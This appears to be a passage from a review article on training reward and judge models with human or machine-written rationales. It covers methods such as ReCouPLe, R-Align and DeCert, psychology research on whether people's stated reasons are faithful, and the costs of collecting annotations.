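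Most of the improvement over the label-only model seems to come from the penalty on the remainder. Without it, average accuracy after the color swap fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the label-only model's 71%. Few reasons were necessary. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy in the pick-up task was still 78.3%.

Another experiment tested transfer to a new task. The reward models learned from attempts to push an object, push it past a wall, and lift it over a wall to a goal, then judged attempts to lift an object to a goal with no wall. Labels alone gave 54.7% accuracy, barely above guessing, while the two versions of ReCouPLe reached 66.3% and 62.7%. Hwang and colleagues also used these rewards to train robot controllers for the new task, and report up to twice the performance of the baselines.

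A program generated all of these preferences and reasons. For the cubes, it marked the recording with the larger cube as preferred and attached the matching sentence. For the other tasks, the simulator's true reward is a sum of components, such as keeping a firm grip or getting past the wall. The program computed how much each component contributed to the preferred recording's advantage, then picked one at random to cite as the reason, with probability proportional to e raised to that contribution. If three components contributed 2, 1 and 0, it would cite them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Hwang and colleagues chose this rule to imitate people, who usually mention the main factor but sometimes a lesser one. Even so, every reason refers to a real part of the reward, with none misremembered or invented. Hwang and colleagues list the lack of real human input as a limitation.

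### What the rationale has to contain

The rationale in the oxygen example, about lower-case markers and respiration, can be used as a hint without changes. The teacher reads it alongside both responses and can connect "respiration" with the entry it refers to, so a remark that applies to only one pair is still useful. But the rationale must identify what decided the preference. "Response 1 is better overall" would give the teacher little beyond the label.

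RLBFF needs properties that a single response either has or lacks. It could turn the oxygen rationale into "follows the requested format: no" and "accuracy of facts: no" for Response 2 if the other annotators raised the same points, but the detail about respiration would be lost. A reason such as "Response 1 explains it a little more clearly" fits badly because it describes a difference in degree between two responses that may both be clear. The agreement filter also discards a fault that only one careful annotator noticed.

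ReCouPLe places the strictest requirements on rationales. The same reasons have to recur across tasks whose misleading features differ, and in the stricter version each reason should also be nearly complete. Suppose an annotator prefers a response because it is both correct and short, but writes only "it is shorter". A hint or criterion based on that sentence would leave out correctness. The stricter penalty would treat any effect of correctness on the score as an error and train the reward model to ignore it. Hwang and colleagues found the looser version better suited to data where many factors affect each preference, and most comparisons between written answers fit that description.

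## Do people's stated reasons reflect how they actually judged?

In Hwang and colleagues' robot experiments, a program wrote the reasons, and it always cited something that contributed to the preference. But a human annotator can prefer a response because it is long and sounds confident, then write that it is more accurate. Whether this harms a model that learns to judge quality depends on what is wrong with the rationale and how training uses it.

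### Faithful, correct and useful

A rationale is faithful if it states the writer's actual reasons for the judgment, correct if its claims about the responses are true, and useful if learning from it makes a model better at judging new responses. It can have any one of these properties without the other two.

In the earlier example, one of two lists of ways to increase oxygen wrongly includes respiration. Suppose an annotator believes that algae use up oxygen and prefers Response 2 because Response 1 recommends growing them. Stating that belief would be faithful, but it would mislead a learner because the belief is false. Another annotator picks Response 1 for its neat layout and writes that it has four entries. This is true, but it wasn't the reason for the choice, and it teaches nothing because both lists have four. A third annotator also chooses by layout but writes that respiration releases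 carbon monoxide. The gas is actually carbon dioxide, and the remark played no part in the choice, but it still directs a learner to the faulty entry. A model trained with a method like Stacey and colleagues' attention guidance, which keeps only the words that a rationale shares with the input, could learn as much from this sentence as from a correct one.

Annotation projects don't necessarily ask annotators to report how they actually judged. The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines from Wang and colleagues forbid first-person statements such as "I think that" and require an opening sentence that names the better response. Annotators therefore write an argument for the label, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to it.

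Tan (2022) argues in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that explaining a label can take a deeper understanding than choosing it. For example, a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule. Even an honest annotator may therefore be unable to explain accurately how they chose a label.

### Misreported influences

Much of the doubt about stated reasons goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passersby in a store chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

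In another of their studies, which is closer to judging text, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one version and cold in the other, but his appearance and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the friendly version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them dislike the teacher, when in fact their dislike of him had made the features irritating. Similarly, an annotator who likes the tone of a response might find its facts more convincing, then cite the facts as the reason for liking it.

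Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that tested when such reports are accurate. Participants read a job application in which the experimenters varied five details, including the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants rated her on four qualities, then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. For intelligence, their estimates correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was −0.31 for likability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Outside observers who read only a brief description of each detail did about equally well, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence.

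Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments with shared theories about what ought to matter, and are right when the theory happens to match how they actually judged. If so, annotators' reasons should be most faithful where the standard is clear, as it is for a calculation, and least faithful for qualities like charm. There would also be little point in collecting the reasons, because an outsider could guess them as well as the annotator can report them, and a language model that sees the pair and its label might do the same.

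The evidence for this pessimistic view is weaker than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that participants may have been right to name some other influence as more important. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) also disputes the stockings result. People usually inspected the stockings from left to right. If they preferred the current pair unless it was worse than the last, they would end up choosing the rightmost pair even though they were comparing quality. Position would then have affected only the order of the comparisons.

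A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks adds that people had no good reason to choose one pair of stockings over another, so any reason they gave had to be wrong. That makes the stocking result weak evidence about choices where a good reason exists. Preference data contain both kinds of choice. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators who consider two responses tied must mark the shorter one as slightly better, then justify that preference like any other. Rationales for slight preferences therefore deserve the least trust, and those for strong preferences probably deserve more.

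### Reasons for choices people did not make

In the stocking study, nobody could tell which individual's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

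Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted suspicions that came up later. Even with unlimited time and two quite different faces, they noticed at most 27% at the time. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Some participants mentioned features that only the face they hadn't chosen had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so those features can't have decided the choice. Other reasons fit only the original face, so the stated reasons sometimes included part of the real basis for the choice.

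The effect, called choice blindness, has held up well in other settings. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues swapped jams and teas, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half. Participants might notice a swap but be too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, although newer measurements of pupil size suggest that some people do register a swap without reporting it.

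Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to preference annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of those choices, they had to justify the response they had rejected, which was presented as the one they had selected. The workers did not report 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then was shown the other response and praised it for accurately describing the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

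The 91% does not mean that 91% of the reasons were invented. Wu had language models sort the justifications by content, then checked their work:

| What the worker wrote | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the response was not the one they had chosen | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Wrote something too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

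Only the 21% are clear cases of people defending a choice they hadn't made. A larger group wrote about the response they had preferred, even though the page showed a different one. The experiment also made mistakes more likely than usual, because the justification page showed only one response, while professional platforms often keep both in view. The result shows that people can give a plausible reason they didn't use when choosing, but it doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary projects, where nobody swaps their choices.

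The vague justifications may be the more practical problem. They were the largest group, and no training method can learn much from them.

### How well people know their own criteria

A better way to estimate everyday faithfulness is to infer what a person cares about from many choices, then compare this with what they say. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used this method in five studies with 1,144 people. In the main task, participants made 100 choices between two homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. A statistical model estimated the weights that best explained their choices.

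The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of movies. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding those participants still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than the participant did. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about their own judgments than outsiders do.

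Annotators have a harder task, though. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of the attributes that could have mattered, whereas an annotator starts with an empty text box and may never think of tone or length. The study's participants were also less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. And people who know their general criteria may still explain a particular choice incorrectly.

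Results for more consequential decisions are less encouraging. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) studied how parents choose schools and found an average correlation of only 0.39 between the weights estimated from participants' choices and their importance ratings. In one of its studies, participants would have made the opposite choice in 464 of 2,828 cases (16%) if they had followed their stated weights. If preference labels showed the same mismatch, a judge that followed the stated criteria perfectly would disagree with about one label in six.

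Expertise doesn't necessarily help people describe how they judge. Newell and Shanks cite a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the weights they said they used had a correlation of 0.34 with the weights estimated from their judgments. But people may recognize their criteria better than they can describe them. In another study that Newell and Shanks review, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of decision patterns and picked the three that looked most like their own. Their own pattern was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. An annotation project might therefore get more faithful reasons by letting annotators choose from several candidates, although the candidates could also suggest reasons the annotators hadn't used.

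### Does giving a reason change the label?

Asking for a reason can also affect the judgment itself. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students rated strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the rest wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking for students who wrote about their major and 0.11 for those who analyzed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams, according to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

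Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and give it too much weight. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written. If the reasons shaped the ratings, they reflected how the students actually judged, but they also made those judgments worse. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Those who analyzed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course, apparently because this made the courses seem more alike. HelpSteer3's guidelines also ask annotators to rate responses on several attributes, so it would be worth testing whether this makes the responses seem more alike to them.

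The jam study is hard to generalize from because the sample was small and expert rankings are a questionable standard for what a student enjoys. The students may have made their ratings match their reasons to look consistent. Most of them tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to rely on memory. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings came closer to the experts', but five people are too few to be conclusive. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) themselves noted that a preference that changes after reflection could be better informed.

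*The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) provides some further support, with five experiments in which deliberation made preferences less consistent. But an experiment with almost 400 participants did not support a related and better-known claim by Dijksterhuis, that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after careful thought.

Having to give a reason may instead make annotators more careful. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Why Is That Relevant?* with workers who rated how relevant web pages were to a search. They compared an ordinary rating task with one that also required a short supporting passage from the page as a rationale. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) report on the same line of work in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, with over 10,000 judgments. They found that rationales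 made the judgments more reliable and that providing them took experienced workers almost no extra time.

The jam and web page results probably differ because the tasks differ. If a worker rates a page as relevant but can't find a passage to support the rating, the rating is probably wrong, and searching for a passage reveals the mistake. But a student who can't explain why a jam tastes good hasn't made a mistake. Alternatively, careless workers may avoid tasks that require a rationale, which would improve average accuracy without making anyone more careful.

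Preference annotation includes both kinds of judgment. Looking for a reason should help an annotator who has to check facts or a word limit, but could distort a choice between two poems. The HelpSteer datasets can't show which effect is larger, because they have no comparison group of annotators who chose without writing a reason. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to write a reason before choosing, after choosing or not at all, then compare their labels with those of experts who had more time.

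### Different reasons for the same label

People can also agree on a label without agreeing on why. Each of the eight factors in the stockbroker study was the most important according to at least one broker. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected 1,415 explanations for 122 sentence pairs in a dataset called LiveNLI and found that some annotators chose the same label for different reasons. These annotators explained their own labels, while the e-SNLI workers explained labels they were given. *LiTEx* (2025), which sorts e-SNLI's free-text rationales into types of reasoning, shows that people can also highlight the same words for different reasons.

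Such variation makes it more likely that a judge rewarded for matching human reasons, as in RationaleRM, gets no credit for a good reason.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues estimated what annotators cite by searching the rationales for keywords. "Accurate" counts as a mention of correctness, for example, and "concise" as a mention of verbosity, which here means length and level of detail in either direction. The figures are the percentages of rationales with at least one keyword:

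| Attribute | All items | Science and engineering | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 39.1 |
| Correctness | 49.4 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 41.9 |
| Verbosity | 31.2 | 33.5 | 38.0 | 21.7 |
| Helpfulness | 16.5 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Complexity | 9.2 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 6.0 |

Some of these differences reflect how people wrote rather than how they judged. Rationales for items in other languages average 144 characters, so they have less room for keywords. The guidelines for code include a question about whether the program has enough comments, which probably explains why rationales for code mention verbosity more often.

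Wang and colleagues describe the search as precise but likely to miss many mentions. It found helpfulness in 39.2% of the older HelpSteer2 rationales, about half the share that a language model found, but complexity in 17.1%, about twice the model's share. The search may therefore not be very precise either. For example, it counts "easy" as a sign of complexity even if the annotator only meant that a response was easy to follow.

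Almost a third of the rationales use a word from the verbosity category, even though length is supposed to decide a ranking only in a tie. Annotators may have let length influence them and said so, or they may have meant completeness, since "detailed" and "thorough" also count as verbosity. Counting keywords can't distinguish these cases or identify annotators who preferred a response for its length but cited its accuracy.

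### Does an unfaithful rationale harm training?

A rationale that an annotator comes up with after choosing a response can still be good for training a model to judge quality. If the annotator picks the right response on instinct and then finds a real error in the other one, the model can learn from that error.

Unfaithful rationales cause trouble when the hidden cause of a judgment and the stated criterion favor different responses. Suppose annotators decide 80 of 100 pairs by correctness and 20 by length, but cite correctness every time. In 15 of those 20, the longer response is also the more correct one, so the rationales can still be correct despite being unfaithful, and they do no obvious harm. In the other five, the annotators have picked the less correct response and have to defend it by inventing an error in the other response or exaggerating a small one.

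Training on labels alone would also include those five bad labels, but rationales make them more harmful by teaching the judge to justify them. A judge trained to imitate the rationales learns to report errors that don't exist. A judge rewarded for matching both the verdict and the reasons, as in RationaleRM, gets full reward on these examples only if it picks the worse response and repeats the false reason. Rationales can also hide the bias from the developer. Comparing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses might reveal it, but someone who only read the rationales would conclude that annotators cared about correctness alone.

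If the developer instead wants to predict what people will choose, faithfulness matters in itself. Length decided 20 of the labels, and a judge that relies on the rationales will miss this. But few developers want a judge to reproduce a preference for length that annotators wouldn't defend. When people cite correctness, they may be stating the standard they would like to apply, which could be a better target than their actual choices. The stricter version of ReCouPLe would in effect enforce that standard, but it would also ignore any legitimate concern the annotator didn't mention.

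An experiment could separate the effects of faithfulness and correctness. Researchers would take pairs of responses and pad one response in each pair with harmless filler for a random half of the annotators. If padding makes many more annotators choose a response, but they cite its accuracy as the reason, a known share of those rationales is unfaithful. Experts would then check whether the faults cited in the rationales are real. The researchers would train identical judges on three sets of rationales, matched for topic, length and label quality: faithful and correct, mostly unfaithful but correct, and incorrect. They would test the judges on pairs where the longer response is worse. If the first two judges did equally well, developers would only need to check rationales for correctness, which is much easier than finding out how an annotator actually judged.

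Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Wu's swaps are a simpler way to collect rationales that are certainly unfaithful, but they produced only 42 clear cases, and Wu did not train a judge on them. Wu did train scalar reward models on an existing preference dataset with some of its labels randomly reversed. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 30%, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Unreliable labels thus seem to make a judge rely more on length. A rationale that identifies a real fault could help with this, even if it didn't decide the annotator's choice.

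## What do human rationales cost, and can machine-written ones replace them?

If a rationale can help a judge model without being the annotator's real reason, a person may not need to write it. A language model can read the same two responses as the annotator and describe a fault in seconds, for well under a cent. The alternatives to buying human rationales are therefore machine-written ones and the extra labels that the same money would buy.

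### Time and pay

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) are among the few to have measured how long people take to write free-text feedback. They built MINT, a benchmark of how well language models solve problems over several rounds of feedback. Two annotators wrote comments on 113 unfinished attempts at reasoning, coding and simulated household tasks, taking 96 seconds per comment on average. At the average US private-sector wage of $33.82 an hour, each comment costs 90 cents.

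Someone explaining a preference has already read both responses to compare them, whereas the MINT annotators had to follow an attempt before they could comment on it. But preference rationales can be long. At an assumed typing speed of 40 words a minute, a HelpSteer2 rationale of about 100 words takes two and a half minutes to type, and a HelpSteer3 rationale takes a little over a minute. The MINT figure falls between the two.

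Highlights can be expensive as well if the text is long. For *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give highlight rationales, annotators marked all the evidence in three kinds of document:

| Document | Average time | Pay per document |
|---|---|---|
| Film review | 5 minutes | about $0.71 |
| Medical document, marked by a medical professional | 31 minutes | $13 |
| Passage of 800 to 1,500 tokens with a yes-or-no question | 21 minutes | $1.50 |

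The passages took longer than the researchers had expected, and the pay came to only about $4.30 an hour. These times include reading the document, so they don't show how much time the highlights added. The extra time varies widely between projects. Rationales added more time than the label itself took for Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, but almost no time for the experienced workers who rated web pages for Kutlu and colleagues. Measured times for writing free-text rationales on preference pairs are hard to find.

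Poor work raises the cost further. In the CoS-E data that Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined, the same placeholder sentence was repeated across almost a tenth of the validation set. If one rationale in ten is unusable, each usable one takes 107 seconds instead of 96, not counting the time spent finding the bad ones.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a preference label takes 60 seconds and a rationale adds 96. The first figure is a round guess and the second is the MINT average. A budget of 167 hours, about $5,600 at the same wage, then buys either 10,000 labeled pairs or about 3,850 pairs with rationales. To be worth buying, a pair with a rationale has to teach the judge as much as 2.6 plain pairs:

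break-even value = 1 + (extra time for the rationale / time for the label)

The result depends heavily on how long the label takes. If an annotator needs five minutes to read two long technical answers, the break-even value falls to 1.3. The value is close to 1 if the rationale takes almost no extra time. Rationales are therefore a better use of annotators' time where judging is slow, as it often is for expert work.

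To compare this with published results, suppose that accuracy rises by a constant amount each time the number of labels doubles. Multiplying the data by 2.6 is about 1.4 doublings, so if each doubling adds one point, rationales have to add 1.4 points on the same pairs to justify their cost. RationaleRM gained 6.1 points with its 14B judge, so at these prices its rationales would be worth their cost unless a doubling added more than 4.4 points. For RM-NLHF's gain of 1.9 points, the limit is about 1.4 points per doubling. Neither group measured how much more labels would have raised accuracy.

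Li and colleagues' experiments come closer to a comparison by price. Their Qwen3-4B judge did as well when trained on 12,000 pairs with human rationales as when trained on 60,000 pairs with only outcome labels. At the assumed prices, the 12,000 pairs would cost as much as 31,200 labels, or about half the price of the larger set. The Gemma3-12B judge did slightly better with the larger set. However, the larger set covered additional subjects, so we can't tell from this comparison how many labels on the same subjects would match the rationales.

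The experiments that compare annotation time train classifiers. Zaidan and colleagues' highlights helped about as much as extra labels that took the same time, and BabbleLabble's rationales were 2.5 to 50 times faster than labels. *ER-Test* (2022) also compares labels and highlights by the time they take. Nobody seems to have compared a judge trained on labels alone with one trained on fewer pairs with rationales, at the same total cost. The experiments on judges use the same pairs with and without rationales, so they don't account for the cost of the rationales.

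### Critiques that a reward model reads

A simple word list can sometimes replace human highlights. *ER-Test* trained sentiment classifiers on short film reviews, using either human highlights or highlights of every word in a sentiment lexicon. Both kinds usually improved accuracy on reviews from other sources, though not on reviews like those used in training, and the lexicon highlights sometimes worked better than the human ones. No such list exists for evasive answers or faulty arguments, so for judge models the usual substitute is a language model.

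*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* makes the strongest claim for machine-written critiques, that one good critique is worth about 40 plain preference pairs. Ye and colleagues had a language model write a short critique of each response separately in 5,000 human-labeled pairs. They attached the critiques to the responses and trained a scalar reward model on the combined text. They tried six language models as critics, and each wrote the critiques for both the training and test items.

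Starting from a base model with 35 billion parameters, they compared the scores on RewardBench with those of reward models trained on more pairs without critiques:

| Critic for the 5,000 pairs | Plain pairs with a similar score | Value of one pair with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat | about 62,000 | 12 plain pairs |
| Command R+ | about 90,000 | 18 plain pairs |
| GPT-4 Turbo | more than 200,000 | more than 40 plain pairs |

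Every pair has two critiques, so a single critique is worth half as much. The baseline was also weak. With 5,000 plain pairs, the reward model chose the right response in only 25% of ordinary chat items, far worse than guessing, but with more labels it exceeded 90%. The critiques were therefore partly replacing data needed to fix an undertrained model. With Command R+ as the critic, their advantage had almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

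A more basic problem is that the critic also reads every test response, which is help that no number of training labels would provide. Command R+ is the only model that Ye and colleagues tested as a judge on its own. They had it score each response from 0 to 10 and counted an item as correct only if the preferred response scored higher. It got 6.7% of the reasoning items right, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first. Many of the failures were probably ties, so asking it to choose between the two responses would have been a fairer test.

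The figure of 40 can't be compared with the break-even value of 2.6, because a human rationale is paid for once, during training, whereas this method needs a new critique for every response the judge scores. An RLHF run may involve hundreds of thousands of responses.

Poor critiques did real damage. Starting from the small base model Llama 2 7B, critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat lowered accuracy on safety from 60.0% to 38.8% and on reasoning from 54.5% to 43.1%. If every RewardBench item counts equally, overall accuracy fell from 53% to 45%, while GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised it to 65%. (Ye and colleagues report a gain of 16 points for GPT-4 Turbo here, but the category scores imply about 12.)

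Good critiques also helped little when a model had already learned from preferences. When the starting model was Command R, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy on difficult chat from 73.9% to 82.5% but lowered it slightly in the other three categories. On PandaLM, another benchmark with human labels, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 51.3%. Developers now usually build judges from models already trained on preferences, so this result is probably more relevant than the large gains on base models.

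### Rationales added to preference data

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, used machine-written rationales only in training. Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate judge, by making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. They told a model which response was preferred, had it explain why, and then trained it to produce that explanation as well:

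loss = DPO loss − γ · ln P(rationale | prompt, both responses, preference)

Here γ sets the weight of the rationale. In the main experiments, the 7B model Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales for its own training.

On the Orca dataset, plain DPO needed 9,000 pairs before GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's about 60% of the time. With rationales, 3,000 pairs were enough, so one pair with a rationale did as much as about three plain pairs. More data raised the win rate above 66%. At the assumed prices, that saving in pairs would justify even human rationales if they worked as well, and the machine-written ones cost almost nothing. Training with rationales also shortened the answers, to an average length of 364 compared with 2,021 for plain DPO.

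The content of the rationales mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them between pairs, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original rationales. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. The win rate below 1% suggests that the shuffled rationales damaged the model's writing in general.

Short general reasons, such as clarity or directness, needed less data to work than detailed reasons about a particular response. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons apply to many pairs, while detailed ones take longer to learn from. This fits Hase and Bansal's condition that a rationale should be informative about other examples. But the experiment trained a model to write answers, not to judge them. A judge that learned only to prefer clear and direct answers could still miss a wrong date, so the advantage may not carry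 over to judges.

### R-Align, and two judges with equal accuracy

Machine-written rationales can also serve as reference rationales. Lai and colleagues' first experiment shows why a developer might want this. They found that RRM-32B, a specialized generative judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They then used each as the judge for RLHF on the same 8B language model. For every prompt, the language model received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 otherwise.

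The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's average score on eight benchmarks kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge. With RRM-32B, it collapsed. The two judges differed greatly in spurious correctness.

R-Align, Lai and colleagues' method for reducing spurious correctness, resembles RationaleRM but is simpler. A judgment earns 1 if the verdict is right and a checking model decides that the rationale captures the main point of the reference, and 0 otherwise. For HelpSteer3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro combined the annotators' comments into a single reference. The rest of the training data had only labels, so Gemini wrote a reason for each label. Using Gemini as the checker throughout training would have cost too much, so the open model GPT-OSS-120B was used instead.

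The first three columns below show accuracy, with the rate of spurious correctness in brackets. The last shows the language model's average score after RLHF with each judge, compared with 53.9 before:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 (59.0) | 88.5 (36.7) | 65.1 (62.4) | about 54.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 (40.0) | 87.9 (20.1) | 65.2 (36.9) | 59.1 |
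| Qwen3-14B, outcome-only | 75.5 (46.9) | 88.1 (29.0) | 65.7 (45.7) | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 (29.2) | 92.0 (14.6) | 65.7 (26.9) | 61.7 |

On HelpSteer3, R-Align cut spurious correctness from 46.9% with outcome-only training to 29.2%. It raised accuracy by less than a point, so developers would have had little reason to prefer it on accuracy alone. But after RLHF, the language model scored 2.3 points higher with the R-Align judge than with the outcome-only judge. The gain averaged about 1.5 points on the four mathematics, science and coding tests and about 4 points on the three general conversation tests. Results were similar with an 8B judge. After RLHF, the language model scored 58.1 with the untrained judge, 57.6 with the outcome-only judge and 59.7 with the R-Align judge.

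The 54.8 for RRM-32B is inferred from the correlations Lai and colleagues report, because they show this run only as a graph. If it is right, RRM-32B barely changed the language model's score, while the other judges raised it by about four to eight points.

Those correlations are the main evidence that checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts predicts its usefulness better than accuracy alone. Across seven judges, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with the RLHF results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of items with both a right verdict and a matching rationale correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But most of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the combined measure. The combined measure is still the better predictor on each benchmark, but six closely related judges are too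 few to establish a general rule.

Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference rationales and graded whether other models' rationales matched them. It also got the best scores, with spurious correctness rates between 1.6% and 5.6%. On PPE-Preference, its verdicts were less accurate than those of the untrained Qwen3-14B (62.7% versus 65.2%), yet its rationales almost never failed to match the references. The simplest explanation is that Gemini tends to give the same reasons each time it is given a pair. The R-Align judges were also trained on Gemini's references, so part of their improvement may come from learning which reasons Gemini tends to give.

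Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's grading with human annotators' on 53 HelpSteer3 items and found high agreement (an F1 of 0.90). This is evidence that Gemini can tell whether a rationale matches its reference, but not that the references are good, because the annotators judged only whether a rationale was consistent with what Gemini had written. Lai and colleagues also argue that valid alternative reasons are rarely a problem, since the strongest models mostly agree with the references. But language models could agree with each other and still miss what people care about. The RLHF results are better evidence for R-Align, especially on the mathematics problems, where the answers don't depend on Gemini's judgment.

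### Grading a rationale without a reference

DeCert, which Sun, Bai and colleagues introduced in *Judging the Justification*, needs human preference labels but no reference rationale. It treats a rationale as an argument for the verdict and grades it from 0 to 1 in three ways.

Soundness measures whether the claims are true and follow from each other. A model splits the rationale into single claims and checks how well the responses support each one (g) and how well it follows from earlier claims (l). A claim's validity q is the lowest value of g · l among the claim itself and all the claims it rests on, so a conclusion can't be more reliable than its weakest premise. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, the lowest q becomes the score s. With w as the criterion's weight,

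soundness = product of s^w over all criteria

Coverage measures whether the rationale deals with the issues that matter. Before seeing any rationale, another model lists up to six such issues and gives each an importance ρ from 1 to 3. Each issue can match only one claim, with a match m of 0, 0.5 or 1:

coverage = Σ ρ · m · q / Σ ρ

Decision support measures whether the verified comparisons are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion gets a value from −1, if it favors the other response, to +1, if it favors the chosen one. Any criterion that the rationale doesn't settle gets the worst possible value, −1. If B is the weighted sum of these values,

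decision support = (1 + B) / 2

For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a rationale shows only that the chosen response is more correct, B is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 and decision support is 0.30. If it also shows that the chosen response follows the instructions better, B rises to 0.20 and decision support to 0.60. This rule would penalize many good human rationales. "Response 2 has the wrong answer" can be a sufficient reason, but it does not address the other three criteria. DeCert in effect trains a judge to be thorough, whereas annotators often write down only the decisive point.

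The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a very low score on any one of them brings it down. In one example, two answers say how long light takes to travel 7.15 trillion meters. Response A gives 6.62 hours, and Response B gives about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two judgments both chose A, but one of them accepted five minutes as correct and preferred A mainly for its presentation. That judgment scored 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1.00 for decision support, or 0.49 overall. The other identified the error and scored 0.98 overall.

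Sun, Bai and colleagues then sampled eight judgments for each of about 12,000 HelpSteer3 items, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and ranked them by

total = (verdict + 0.5 · quality) / 1.5

where the verdict counts 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A right verdict scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so quality only decides between judgments with equally good verdicts. They first trained the judge to imitate the best judgments, then used DPO to make better judgments more likely than worse ones. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs consisted of two right verdicts whose quality differed by more than 0.25. The table compares the results with outcome-only training on the same data:

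| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Outcome-only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome-only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2 | 52.0 |

In the same tests, the 8B R-Align judge scored 72.8% and 48.6%. The outcome-only Qwen3-8B also beat R-Align on RM-Bench and came within half a point on JudgeBench, so these results don't show that grading without references is better. The gains over outcome-only training are the fairer measure, but they may partly reflect a larger number of DPO pairs, since outcome-only training can't use groups in which every verdict is right.

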